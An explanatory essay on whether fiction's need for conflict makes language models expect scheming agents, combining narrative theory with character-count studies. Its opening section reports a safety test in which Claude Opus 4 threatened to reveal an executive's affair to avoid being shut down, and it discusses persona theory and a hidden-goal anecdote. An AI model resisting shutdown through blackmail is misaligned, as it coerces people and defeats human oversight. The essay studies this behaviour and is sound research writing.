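# Does fiction's need for conflict skew the personas language models adopt?

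## What exactly is being asked?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of human writing, including fiction. Because stories usually depend on conflict, some researchers suspect that models learn to expect more scheming and betrayal from a character with goals than ordinary life would justify. This would matter most when a company uses a model as an agent, which means letting it take actions such as sending email rather than only answer questions.

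The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes a safety test that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran in 2025. The model monitors the email of an invented company, Summit Bridge. It reads that an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut it down, and that Johnson is having an affair. The model could carry on with its work, or write to someone and argue against the decision. Claude Opus 4 threatened to tell Johnson's wife in 96% of runs. The testers had designed the situation to encourage this, and Anthropic had seen nothing like it in real use, but the model came up with the threat itself. Where did its idea of how such a character would act come from?

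In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) considered three explanations for such conduct. Training might have rewarded it by accident, habits from another part of training might have carried over badly, or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the gap was largely responsible, and that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it. A gap explains why the model fell back on its pretraining, but not what it had learned there or whether that came from fiction.

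### Models, personas and the Assistant

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of making a language model. The model receives a stretch of text from a book, a news article or a web forum and predicts what comes next, and the training process adjusts its internal numbers to make the next prediction a little better. A model with only this training is called a base model. Base models continue documents, which makes them awkward to use. Given a question about the capital of France, a base model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, as Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* illustrates, because lists of such questions are common in its training text. If the same question is written as part of a dialogue between a user and an assistant, the most likely next line is an answer.

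To predict text about people, a model has to keep track of what those people believe and want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example in which the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a short passage about two former colleagues. Linda wants David to recommend her for a senior post, but David secretly wants the same post, and Linda ends up with a lukewarm reference. Writing this passage coherently requires keeping track of what Linda and David each believe and want. The plot is also a small betrayal between rivals, but Marks and colleagues chose it to make a different point, and one passage doesn't show how common such plots are.

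A character that a model simulates in this way, with traits and aims, is a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona more carefully as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. People write stiffly at work and loosely to friends, but they respond consistently to a given kind of situation, so persona and situation together predict behaviour. On this definition, David's lukewarm reference is only a symptom of his persona, which is whatever would lead him to do something similar next time. The persona belongs to the character and tells us little about the model that simulates it.

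Some personas are more probable than others before a model has any details to go on. The persona prior is this set of starting probabilities, as they stand before post-training (the later stage, described below) or the particulars of a prompt narrow them down. An essay from March 2023, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, proposed that a prompt then updates the prior in a roughly Bayesian way, which one can write as

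P(persona | prompt) ∝ P(persona) × P(prompt | persona)

A character's probability, given the prompt, depends on how probable the character was to begin with and on how well the prompt fits text about characters of that sort. Suppose there are only two personas, a schemer with a prior of 5% and a loyal employee with a prior of 95%, and a prompt with a secret affair and a looming shutdown is 19 times as likely to occur in text about schemers as in text about loyal employees. The two personas are then equally probable, and half the continuations will be the schemer's. This is an idealisation, and real models may not follow it closely. On this account, fiction could raise the schemer's probability by making schemers more common overall or by making certain situations a strong sign that a schemer is present.

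Developers want a useful assistant rather than a machine that only continues documents, so they train the base model further, using examples and rewards. This stage is called post-training. In dialogues with users, the resulting model writes the turns of a persona called the Assistant. Marks and colleagues distinguish this character from the "AI assistant", the whole product that people use. According to their persona selection model, post-training selects and refines one of the many characters available from pretraining. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, adds that even before post-training a base model can play a rudimentary Assistant by completing dialogues.

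Minder and colleagues point out that pretraining accounts for the vast majority of the data a model processes. They describe the finished Assistant as the nearest available blend of voices from the corpus, with post-training as a light anchor. Much of the disagreement in this area is about whether post-training's influence is really that light.

### The argument in four links

Spelled out, the worry about fiction is a chain:

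1. Stories need conflict.
2. Conflict makes schemers and power seekers common among the characters who act.
3. The text that models train on carries this pattern.
4. A model cast as an agent draws on the pattern when it produces its character's next move.

If any one link fails, the conclusion fails too. Perhaps stories do not need conflict, and only some storytelling traditions prize it. Or perhaps they need conflict but not villains. Conflict is any opposition between what a character wants and another character, the character's own self, an institution or the world, so a story about a sailor in a storm can have conflict without a villain.

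The argument that conflict leads to schemers concerns agentic characters, who pursue aims by their own actions and so change what happens. Usurpers are agentic, but so are detectives and parents looking for a lost child. If the decent ones outnumber the usurpers, a model could learn from fiction that agentic people are mostly well-meaning. An antagonist is a character who opposes the protagonist, and not every antagonist is a schemer. An honest police officer can be the antagonist of a story about a likeable thief. A villain is an antagonist who is also morally bad. Power seeking is a narrower category still, and means trying to gain or keep control, wealth, status or one's own continued operation beyond what a task needs. The blackmail of Kyle Johnson would qualify.

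Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, observe that the most popular training datasets have included substantial collections of novels since the first generation of GPT, OpenAI's series of models. How much those novels matter relative to code, manuals and forum posts is a separate question. Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026), in *The Storyteller in the Model*, think the share of novels may not be decisive, because journalism, blog posts and personal essays follow storytelling conventions too. In the same paper, a review with no new experiment, they also hold that prosocial narratives dominate human text. If they are right, the pattern in the corpus could favor prosocial personas over villains.

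Most of the argument has been about the last link, from text to conduct. In the discussion under *the void*, an essay about the Assistant as a half-written character, one commenter offered a toy model with a "good" and a "bad" persona. The commenter guessed that extra discussion of AI misbehaviour in the training text might shift the balance between them by a couple of bits, changing the odds about fourfold, and argued that post-training should swamp this difference because its effect is many orders of magnitude larger. Another commenter replied that many different characters would behave well throughout post-training, some of them deceptively, and that pretraining text may determine which of these the model ends up with. The email case gives this reply some support. Kutasov and colleagues report that, when Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its standard training for helpful and harmless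 behaviour consisted of ordinary chat, with no practice at using tools as an agent. That training may therefore have had little effect on how the model behaved as an agent, even if it strongly shaped its behaviour in chat.

Besides post-training, this link could break if a model learns about villains without the Assistant becoming more like them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment with two kinds of human character: helpful ones who start talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something, and dismissive ones who talk about crows. After training on these stories, the Assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit more often than the dismissive characters'. So a corpus full of villains might have little effect on an Assistant that does not resemble them. But the same paper found that when otherwise likeable characters turn on someone under provocation, the Assistant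 picks up that behaviour too.

Some evidence also suggests that current models have trouble playing villains. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested role-play on a balanced set of 800 characters and found that the average score for faithfulness fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. But those models were asked to play villains, and the email test concerns whether a model starts acting like one without being asked.

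On the other side, story framing can steer an agent. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games with the same choices and stages but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft. For the actions that gather information (reading documents, talking to people, running tests), the story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in behaviour as the agent's assigned personality. Agents talked more in the medical story and ran more tests in the crime story, and in two of the three games the favoured action was associated with failure. Wang and colleagues reasonably infer that these habits come from stereotypes in pretraining text, but they did not vary the training text to check, and the model never played a villain or an AI with something to lose.

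### A general claim and a narrow one

"Fiction corrupts the model" can mean two different claims. The general claim is that plots of all kinds skew the model's prior for any agent, human or artificial. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* gave an early version. It remarked, without offering a count, that antagonists are so common that it is easier to list the plots without one. It then argued that after a well-behaved character appears, a model will treat the opposite character as fairly likely to appear too. Rigby and colleagues extend a similar idea to human writing in general.

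The narrow claim is that stories about evil AI skew the prior for AI characters in particular. *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment* hypothesizes that models learn this pattern from science fiction, which probably depicts machines whose goals diverge from their creators' far more often than machines that behave, and carry it over into situations that are not stories. If so, models that never trained on such stories should misbehave less. That is expensive to check, so the post proposes a cheaper test. Researchers would describe the replacement of an AI in either dramatic or mundane language, ask the model for either a science fiction story or a realistic forecast, and count how often the AI in the answer turns on its makers. If dramatic wording made this more common even in the realistic forecasts, that would suggest the trope affects more than the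 stories models write, though the post concedes that answers about a hypothetical case could not settle the matter.

An anecdote from Marks and colleagues supports the narrow claim. They began Claude Opus 4's answer with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that particular goal. Because their opening words had already supplied the idea of a secret goal, the example shows where the model found the goal's content but is little evidence of whether it would otherwise have had one.

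The two claims make different predictions. If the email test were about a human clerk who is about to lose the job and has found the same compromising messages, a model playing the clerk should scheme too under the general claim, while the narrow claim gives no special reason to expect it. The remedies differ as well, because deleting every story about a rogue computer would still leave human villains such as Iago in the corpus. Experiments that add or remove stories about AI therefore bear mainly on the narrow claim. *Story Imprinting* is unusual because all its characters were human, yet the Assistant still changed. However, its stories were only 500 to 1,000 words long and lacked a clear plot, so they show that traits can pass from human characters to the Assistant but leave open whether conflict in a plot has any effect.

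### Overrepresented compared with what?

People who make either claim tend to say that fiction "overrepresents" bad behaviour, but the word means nothing without a baseline. If the baseline is real life, films greatly exaggerate killing. *This is the End*, a study of popular films, found that most of the main death-related events were attacks, while medical deaths and accidents were rare. In the United States, homicide causes less than 1% of deaths.

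Compared with the news, films may hardly exaggerate homicide at all. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from* compared American causes of death in 2023 with the causes mentioned in articles from three news outlets. Homicide made up 52% of the death-related coverage at Fox News, according to Ara's *What do we die of?* (2025). The comparison is rough because it sets events in films against mentions in articles, but the gap between 1% and 52% is too wide for the difference in units to explain. A comparison with real life also depends on the time and place chosen. *Death is certain, the time is not*, a study of who survives in the television series *Game of Thrones*, compares the show's many violent deaths with estimates that violence caused about 15% of deaths in prehistoric societies and about 25% in societies without a state.

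Scheming and power seeking in fiction can be compared with more than one baseline. One is the behavior of real people. Employees who learn they are being replaced presumably very seldom blackmail the boss, so a model that often predicts blackmail is wrong about people. Another baseline is non-fiction, which is what would remain if developers removed fiction from the training data. Court reports and political history also contain many schemers, so anyone who blames fiction in particular has to show that it is worse than these sources.

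The third baseline is the conduct developers want from an assistant. Marks and colleagues list traits they would like Claude to have that rarely appear in fiction, including comfort with being turned off or modified and ease with having no lasting memory. Fiction falls far short of this standard, but so does nearly everything else people have written. A memoir is no more likely than a thriller to feature someone who is content to be switched off. Such a mismatch can be a good reason to add new kinds of text to the training data, but it can exist even if conflict in plots does not cause it.

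## Do stories need conflict?

Writing manuals often treat conflict as essential to any story. The theory behind this advice is older than the manuals, and much of it comes from people studying one kind of story at a time.

### From Aristotle to Greimas

Aristotle's *Poetics*, a work from the fourth century BCE mainly about Greek tragedy, supports a rule that tragedies need trouble and change, but hardly a rule that someone must oppose the hero. Aristotle divided every tragedy into a complication, which lasts until the hero's fortune turns, and an unravelling, which runs from there to the end. He thought the best plots turn through a reversal, in which an action brings about the opposite of what someone intended. In Sophocles' *Oedipus the King*, for example, a well-meaning messenger tries to free Oedipus from a fear about his mother, but what he reveals helps to prove that the fear was justified.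 Aristotle's definition of tragedy doesn't mention struggle, and he thought the fall of an utter villain was a poor subject for a tragedy. He preferred a moderately virtuous hero whose downfall comes from an error.

The French critic Ferdinand Brunetière came nearer to such a rule in 1894 with his "law of the drama". Every play, he held, shows someone striving toward a goal and aware of the means they are using. The obstacle determines the kind of play. If it is insurmountable, like fate, the laws of nature or frenzied passion, the play is a tragedy. If it is a social prejudice that the hero might overcome, the play is a drama in the narrower sense. If it is bad luck or an absurd mismatch between means and ends, the play is a farce. Only comedy is defined by opposition from another person, in a contest between two wills of similar strength.

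Brunetière also limited the law to the theatre, and regarded the novel as the opposite of drama. Figaro, in Beaumarchais' play, wants to keep Count Almaviva away from his bride, and whenever one scheme fails he invents another. The hero of Lesage's novel *Gil Blas* has no particular aim and drifts by chance from robber to doctor's assistant to servant. Citing the law as a rule for all fiction extends it to the very form Brunetière contrasted with drama. This is a serious limit for language models, since they learn from novels too.

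Some plays don't fit the law either. In Aeschylus' *Agamemnon*, the king comes home and his wife kills him before he knows there is anything to fight. The balcony scene in *Romeo and Juliet* holds an audience even though the lovers want the same thing. In the 1910s, cases like these led to a rival view that a play needs a crisis, meaning a rapid turn in someone's fortunes, which is close to Aristotle's reversal. On this view, conflict is one common way to produce a crisis.

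In *Morphology of the Folktale* (1928), the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp broke 100 Russian fairy tales from Afanasyev's collection into functions, which are acts defined by what they contribute to the story, regardless of who performs them. A dragon that kidnaps a princess and a witch who kidnaps a boy perform the same function. He found that each tale needs either villainy or a lack to set it going. He lists nineteen forms of villainy, including kidnapping, spoiling the crops and declaring war. In a tale that begins with a lack, the hero has no bride, wants a firebird or has run out of money, and goes looking for what he lacks. Villainy and lack play the same role in the plot. If a princess steals Ivan's talisman, Ivan has no talisman, and a tale can just as well begin with him not having one and nobody to blame.

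What follows varies too. Across the 100 tales, Propp found a struggle with the villain 41 times and a difficult task, such as one a princess sets for a suitor, 33 times. Some plots have neither. In "The Swan-Geese", geese carry off a little boy, and his sister finds him in the witch Baba Yaga's hut, grabs him and runs. The tale has a villain but no fight, so 41 is not the number of tales with villains. A tale that begins with a lack may also introduce treacherous brothers later.

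This has a weakness as evidence for a law. Later in the book, Propp defines a tale as a development that starts from villainy or a lack, so a story that started from neither would not have qualified. He also explained away "Emelya the Fool", which begins when the fool catches a pike, by treating the catch as an episode from the middle of a tale that had moved to the front. Still, he did not claim that all stories work this way. He noted that thousands of tales don't resemble fairy tales, and that one could easily imagine a wonderful fairy tale built on a different plan.

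A. J. Greimas, a linguist working in France, made the widest claim in 1966. Herman (2000), in *Existentialist Roots of Narrative Actants*, traces how Greimas combined the roles in Propp's tales with a theory of grammar. The linguist Lucien Tesnière had compared a sentence to a small drama, with the verb as the action and the nouns as participants, which he called actants. Greimas treated a story as a long sentence with slots that different characters can fill. TECFA's *Actancial model*, a teaching page from the University of Geneva, lists six slots: a subject who wants an object, the object, a helper, an opponent, a sender who starts the quest and a receiver for whom the object is wanted.

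Greimas meant these roles to apply to all narratives, but he reached them by abstraction, not by surveying a wider range of stories. TECFA holds that the scheme can model a whole story only if it is a simple one, such as a myth or quest. The opponent role is also very broad. Herman's examples of opponents are Claudius in *Hamlet*, the Devil in *The Brothers Karamazov* and Léonce Pontellier, the conventional husband in *The Awakening*. One character can also be a helper in one part of a story and an opponent in another. According to Praxis' *The actant or actantial model*, a Danish teaching page, the actants outside fairy tales are often abstractions such as the protagonist's own traits, so a shy man's opponent may be his shyness.

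### Which conflicts need a villain?

*Story Generation from Visual Inputs* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos, 2024), a survey of programs that write stories from pictures, lists conflicts with another character, oneself, society, nature and unavoidable circumstances, such as fate. Only conflict with another character requires an antagonist. Society may act through one, such as a judge or a landlord, but it can also thwart someone through a custom that everybody follows without anyone in particular defending it.

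Characters who oppose each other can both be decent. Hegel, whose account of tragic conflict underlies Brunetière's law, read Sophocles' *Antigone* as a collision between two justified claims. Antigone owes her dead brother a burial, and Creon, the king, owes it to the city to enforce its laws.

Antagonists also vary by genre. *Revisiting Northrop Frye's Four Myths Theory with Large Language Models* (Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado, 2026) gives each of the critic Northrop Frye's four basic genres its own kind of antagonist. Comedy has a pompous blocker, like the foolish father in Molière's *Le Bourgeois gentilhomme*. Romance, in the old sense of a heroic quest, has a villain, like the demon king Ravana in the *Ramayana*. Satire has a dystopian idol, like Big Brother in *1984*, whom most readers would also call a villain. Tragedy has someone who restores order, like Macduff in *Macbeth*.

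Looking for a story's schemers among its antagonists can miss them. In *Macbeth*, the protagonist is a murderer who wants the crown, and the antagonist is an honest man. Fiction could therefore have few wicked antagonists and still have many power seekers.

Soares de Lima and colleagues tested their four roles by asking six language models whether characters from 40 works fitted them. The models' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepting right pairings and rejecting wrong ones, averaged 82.5%. But the researchers used only works in which they could fill all four roles, including the antagonist's, so we can't use the result to estimate how many stories have no antagonist.

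The difference a villain makes is easiest to see when the rest of the plot stays the same. Suppose a farmer's harvest fails and she must fetch seed potatoes from a town two days' walk away, over a pass that snow will close within the week. She hires a guide.

In one version, a moneylender holds mortgages on the village's fields and will own them if nobody plants in spring. He pays the guide to take the farmer up the wrong valley. On the second night she finds the moneylender's coins in the guide's pack, slips away while he sleeps, and gets over the pass just before the snow.

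The other version has no moneylender, and the guide is honest. On the second day he breaks an ankle. The farmer can still reach the town in time if she leaves him in a hut with most of their food, but probably not if she helps him down the mountain. She leaves him, buys the potatoes, and comes back for him through the snow.

Both versions have a complication and a reversal, since the guide she hired to get her there quickly delays her instead. Both also begin with a lack and show a will working against obstacles. The moneylender is the opponent in the first version, and the weather and the broken ankle fill that role in the second. But the first version contains a schemer, a paid accomplice and a secret plan that nearly works, while nobody in the second means any harm. A third version could have an antagonist who isn't a villain, such as a buyer from another hungry village who wants the same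 potatoes.

The moneylender is more practical to write about than the mountain, although none of the four theories gives a writer a reason to prefer him. He can respond to each of the farmer's moves, and she can argue with him, threaten him or trick him, so he provides material for many scenes, while a mountain can only produce another accident. If fiction does lean toward villains, this convenience may explain it better than anything stories need. Measuring how strongly it leans would require counting characters.

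### Stories without opposition

The American novelist Ursula K. Le Guin, who published *Writing without conflict* in 1989, rejected the idea that conflict is the one model for a story. In *The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction*, she compares the usual plot to an arrow that flies straight to its target and kills it. She proposes that a novel is more like a gatherer's bag, holding people, things and events in relation to one another. Conflict may be one of those relations, but she calls the "reduction of narrative to conflict" absurd. She also thinks the hero fits poorly in this kind of novel, because he needs to be raised above everything else.

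This is an objection to making conflict the whole of a story, and Le Guin was happy to have some in hers. She lists creation myths, jokes and trickster tales among the old forms that already tell the other kind of story, and describes her own science fiction as having "far more tricks than conflicts". But a trickster is a schemer, if usually an amusing one, so stories with less conflict would not necessarily have fewer deceivers.

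Barrow, in *Form As Function*, goes further and argues that conflict-driven plots and carrier-bag plots imply different commitments about individualism and collectivism. The evidence is Barrow's comparative reading of works by a handful of writers, including George Orwell and Octavia Butler. A much larger sample would be needed to show that the form of a plot usually determines what sort of agent a story presents as admirable.

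Brunetière wrote that "Orientals" had no drama because they were fatalists. This was false, and he wrote it even though he had published an article on Chinese theatre eight years earlier. East Asia also has a well-known story structure that does not rest on a contest. It is called kishōtenketsu in Japanese and goes back to the structure of Chinese four-line poems. The first part introduces something, the second develops it, the third turns to something apparently unrelated, and the fourth brings the two together.

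Teachers often illustrate the four parts of kishōtenketsu with a Japanese verse. The first line introduces a thread merchant's two daughters, and the second gives their ages. The third is about warlords, who kill with bows and arrows, and in the fourth the daughters kill with their eyes. Nobody in the verse pursues a goal or resists anyone. The pleasure comes from the jump to the warlords, which makes no sense until the last line explains it. Writers also use the form for essays, and many stories that follow it contain fights. Kishōtenketsu therefore shows that a sequence can hold together without opposition, but not that East Asian fiction is generally peaceful.

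Other examples are easy to find. In the picture book *Goodnight Moon*, a small rabbit says goodnight to the objects in its room, and nothing else happens. Japan has a genre of comics and animation called iyashikei, or "healing", which follows characters through quiet days and aims to soothe its audience.

Language models learn from lullabies and jokes as well as stories, and what they learn about people from a text does not depend on what a critic calls it. A critic could defend the rule that stories need conflict by calling *Goodnight Moon* a lullaby, perhaps, and the verse about the daughters a joke, but that makes conflict part of the definition of "story".

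Another way to defend the rule that stories need conflict is to stretch the word "conflict". The rabbit is then in conflict with sleep, and the verse sets arrows against eyes. Oliveira and colleagues allow this by saying that conflict, broadly understood, covers any tension that influences characters. By that definition, someone who can't choose between soup and salad has a conflict, and almost no story can break the rule.

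If "conflict" is defined so widely that every story has it, the rule that stories need conflict doesn't help the argument about language models. The next step in that argument is that conflict produces schemers, which is plausible only if "conflict" means people working against each other. In the wide sense, the share of stories with conflict that contain a schemer is the same as the share of all stories that contain one, which is the number the argument was supposed to predict. Someone who uses the wide sense to show that all stories have conflict, and the narrow sense to show that conflict produces schemers, has changed the meaning of "conflict" partway through the argument.

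It seems better to keep "conflict" for opposition to what a character wants. By that definition, both versions of the potato story contain conflict but the verse about the daughters does not, so the claim that all stories need conflict is false. Its defenders can still make a checkable claim about frequency, that the exceptions tend to be short or little read, because opposition is good at holding attention. The verse is four lines long and the picture book takes a few minutes. A 400-page novel has to give the reader a reason to go on, and an obstacle the hero hasn't yet overcome is a reliable one.

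### What gets told outside fiction

Le Guin grants part of that last reply. She writes that prehistoric people in temperate and tropical regions got 65 to 80% of their food by gathering, yet mammoth hunters dominate the cave paintings. A hunt has blood, danger and a hero, while she thinks it is hard, though not impossible, to tell a gripping tale about husking wild oats. Her scene is a parody rather than an account of prehistory, but the hunt in it really happened, so the hunters' story crowded out stories about gathering without the hunters inventing anything.

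Scholars of narrative call this quality tellability, and editors look for something like it when choosing what to print. Media researchers call the editors' criteria news values, and their lists regularly include conflict, bad news, surprise and powerful people. A finance director who retires on schedule gets a line in the business pages at most, while one who hid losses from the board gets a long article explaining how. Homicide causes a tiny share of American deaths but gets a large share of the coverage of death, as one would expect from this kind of selection.

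History has a similar bias, partly because historians depend on what earlier people thought worth recording. Court files, for example, cover neighbours who quarrelled over a boundary but not those who agreed about it. Social historians have tried to correct for this by using parish registers and account books, but the history most people read is still largely about wars, successions and conspiracies.

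Novelists decide who meets whom and what they do to each other, while reporters can only choose among events that happened. *Extraction and Analysis of Fictional Character Networks* (Labatut and Bost, 2019) surveys research that maps the contacts between characters in novels, plays and films. Many of these maps do not have the shape of real social networks, which Labatut and Bost attribute to the writer's need for a clear and appealing plot. The finding doesn't cover how well characters behave, but it shows that invention can move a story away from life in ways that selection alone would not. Invention could also make a story kinder than life, since a novelist can write in a loyal friend or a just ending.

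Stories have a strong tendency to include conflict, at least when they are long and have to keep their readers, but the claim that they need it is too strong. Calling the tendency strong is itself a judgement, because only Propp, of the four theorists, worked from a fixed sample and counted. The conflict can be trouble of any kind, and a lack, a storm or an honest rival can start a plot without a villain. Any claim that stories favour schemers therefore needs separate evidence about which characters in actual stories drive the action and what they are trying to get.

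## Are power seekers overrepresented among fictional characters who act?

The argument about language models depends on what share of the fictional characters who pursue aims by their own actions are after power. Most available counts measure something close to this. Some cover what antagonists want, and others cover how many characters are wicked, whether or not those characters do much. The most detailed count covers British novels from Jane Austen to E. M. Forster.

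### What Victorian antagonists want

Two literary scholars, Joseph Carroll and Jonathan Gottschall, and two psychologists, John Johnson and Daniel Kruger, listed about 2,000 characters from 201 novels in an online questionnaire. They published their first results in *Hierarchy in the Library* (2008). *Graphing Jane Austen* (Carroll, Johnson and colleagues, 2012), a later article on the same data, reports that 519 scholars and students of Victorian literature filled in 1,470 questionnaires on 435 of the characters.

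Each respondent picked a character and chose one of four roles for it: protagonist, antagonist, or a friend or associate of either. They rated from one to five how much each of 12 motives mattered to the character. They also rated five of the character's personality traits and their own feelings about the character. When several people rated the same character, the team averaged their scores and used the role that most of them chose.

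Some motives tended to occur in the same characters, so the team combined them. Social dominance combines wanting wealth, power and prestige. Constructive effort combines learning, making things, making friends and helping people outside the family. In the scores below, zero is the average character and each point is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely characters differ.

| Motive | Male protagonists | Female protagonists | Male antagonists | Female antagonists |
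|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social dominance | −0.03 | −0.26 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Constructive effort | 0.59 | 0.41 | −0.64 | −0.50 |
| Romance | −0.20 | 0.40 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
| Subsistence | 0.34 | −0.08 | 0.04 | −0.46 |
| Nurture | −0.11 | 0.34 | −0.61 | −0.14 |

Antagonists score clearly above average on only one motive, social dominance. Carroll and colleagues describe them as exclusively preoccupied with it, and say that protagonists cooperate and don't try to dominate others.

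The figures fit the first description better than the second. Male protagonists score −0.03 on dominance, so they want wealth, power and prestige about as much as the average character does. The groups also overlap. If each group's scores followed a bell curve as wide as the whole cast's, a randomly chosen male protagonist would score higher on dominance than a randomly chosen male antagonist about a quarter of the time. The real curves are probably narrower, which would make this less common but not rare.

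Virtually all the characters in Austen's novels, good and bad, want to gain or keep high rank and material comfort, according to Carroll and colleagues. Her antagonists put these things above everything else, while her protagonists also weigh people's character. Elizabeth Bennet marries a very rich man at the end of *Pride and Prejudice*, but she had turned him down when she thought badly of him. Nearly all the characters a model would learn from in Austen want status, but those willing to sacrifice other people for it are mostly antagonists.

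### From antagonists to everyone who acts

The survey tells us how likely a character is to seek power if they are an antagonist. The argument needs to know how likely a character is to seek power if they act. These can be very different. A novel about one ruthless uncle and nine enterprising, decent relatives has a power seeker for its only antagonist, but only one in ten of its active characters is a power seeker. In general,

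P(seeks power | acts) = P(antagonist | acts) × P(seeks power | antagonist who acts) + P(not antagonist | acts) × P(seeks power | other character who acts)

We can do a similar calculation with the survey's average scores, using protagonists and antagonists as a proxy for the characters who act. Giving men and women equal weight, antagonists average 0.92 on dominance and protagonists about −0.15. The combined average is zero when antagonists make up 14% of the main characters, or about one for every six protagonists. With any larger share of antagonists, the main characters are, on average, more set on wealth, power and prestige than the average character. If a third of them are antagonists, their average is 0.2 standard deviations above zero, and if half are, it is 0.4.

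Most of these novels probably have more than one antagonist for every six protagonists, and Austen's seem to. Carroll and colleagues name 15 of her characters, from Wickham to Mrs. Norris, as examples of antagonistic characters, while the survey covered 56 Austen characters, including friends and relations. So power seeking is probably more common among these novels' main characters than among their minor ones, though the difference looks modest.

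But the zero on this scale is the average fictional character, who may be greedier or kinder than the average person. In the 2008 paper, the team tried to settle this by appealing to common sense. In a passage that Overcoming Bias' *Data On Fictional Lies* quotes at length, they ask readers to imagine that the real world contains two kinds of people, those who want only wealth, power and prestige, and those who have almost no interest in them and almost always win. Since nobody believes this, the team concludes, novels must exaggerate. But the world they describe doesn't quite match their own data, in which male protagonists have an ordinary appetite for status.

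A later paper, *Portrayal of Personality in Victorian Novels Reflects Modern Research Findings* (Johnson, Carroll and colleagues, 2011), compared the characters with real people more directly. It found that the novels mostly agree with modern personality psychology but exaggerate the importance of agreeableness, the tendency to be warm and cooperative. In Pacific Standard's *Victorian Novels Provide Timeless Psychological Insights*, the researchers suggest that the novelists may have been promoting "getting along over getting ahead". This emphasis may not be unique to the Victorians. *Personality Concepts in Early 20th Century American Literature* mentions an analysis of 1,057 epithets in Homer's *Iliad*, most of which concerned agreeableness or conscientiousness.

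Fiction can exaggerate a trait's importance without lowering characters' average score on it. Male and female protagonists score 0.25 and 0.52 on agreeableness, while male and female antagonists score −1.13 and −1.19, a wider gap than on dominance. Fiction could produce this gap by making good people nicer than real ones and bad people nastier. Characters would then be more extreme in both directions, with no overall lean toward villainy.

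### How far to trust the ratings

Raters generally agreed with one another. Overcoming Bias reports 87% agreement, and agreement was higher for well-known characters such as Elizabeth Bennet, whom 80 of 81 people called a protagonist. But most characters had few raters. Elizabeth, Emma Woodhouse and Jane Eyre account for 223 of the 1,470 questionnaires, which leaves an average of fewer than three for each of the other 432 characters. The role and motives recorded for an obscure character may therefore reflect one person's reading.

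A more serious problem is that the same person chose each character's role and rated their motives. Someone who finds Mr. Collins grasping may call him an antagonist for that reason, even though he does little to stop anyone from getting what they want. In their book on the survey, also called *Graphing Jane Austen*, Carroll, Gottschall and colleagues (2012) write that most disputes about whether a character was good or bad involved characters with a borderline mix of protagonist-like and antagonist-like features. That suggests raters were using features such as greed to decide the role. If so, part of the link between antagonists and dominance comes from how people use the word "antagonist". A cleaner design would have one group assign roles from the plot alone, for example by asking who obstructs the protagonist, and another group rate motives.

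The researchers had predicted that antagonists would mainly want wealth, power and prestige, and some raters may also have expected this. One of the team's invitations, *Collective research project on the construction of characters in Victorian novels*, opens with "Dear Fellow Darwinians". This probably matters less, because the team also wrote to English departments around the world and to mailing lists about Victorian fiction.

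The choice of novels could matter more. A scholar of Victorian literature who writes as The Little Professor objects in *Perhaps I am not sufficiently evolved* that the list includes only a handful of non-realist books, and wonders how Catholic novels or radical fiction for working-class readers would have changed the results. The same critic rejects the team's claim that the novels promote equality. Mainstream Victorian novels often portrayed equality as horrifying, and their domineering characters are frequently the ones who want to level society.

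This last objection affects any count of power seekers. Suppose a novel has a mill owner who will do anything to keep control of his mill, and a worker who organises a strike to take it from him. Both want control of the mill, but a conservative novelist may present only the worker as hungry for power, and a radical one only the owner. Readers asked about motives will tend to accept the novelist's portrayal, so the survey partly measures whose ambitions the novelist disapproved of.

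### Counting everyone in the scene

A count of characters of all kinds, good and bad, avoids having to start from antagonists. The researchers behind *Too Good to be Bad*, whose role-play test used equal numbers of saints and villains, drew those characters from a much larger and less even collection. It has 54,591 portrayals of characters in 23,191 scenes. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted them into four moral levels:

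| Level | Share of portrayals |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 23.6% |
| Flawed but good | 46.3% |
| Egoists, who are self-serving and manipulative | 27.5% |
| Villains, who set out to harm others or cause chaos | 2.6% |

Seventy percent of the portrayals are of fundamentally decent characters, and outright villains are rare. Concern about fiction should focus mostly on the egoists, who put their own interests first without wishing anyone harm. Blackmailing an executive to avoid being shut down is closer to an egoist's behaviour than to that of someone who enjoys chaos.

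Although most characters are decent, egoists and villains can still appear in many scenes. If they were distributed at random, roughly half the scenes would contain at least one, because the collection averages 2.4 portrayals per scene.

These shares describe scenes selected for role-play. The researchers dropped scenes that lacked enough background to act out, so quiet stretches of a book are probably missing. The shares also cover both passive and active characters, and nobody applied the same labels to real people. 30% seems high for a typical office, but Gemini might also label many people in an ordinary budget meeting as egoists. Running the same classifier on transcripts and memoirs would be an easy way to check.

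The share of villains also depends heavily on how a villain is defined. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) marked 21 of the 95 characters in another role-play collection as villains, or 22%, because their dialogue might produce biased or harmful content. That is more than eight times the 2.6% in the other collection. Some of the gap may come from which characters each collection includes, but this definition can also cover characters who are foul-mouthed without being malicious.

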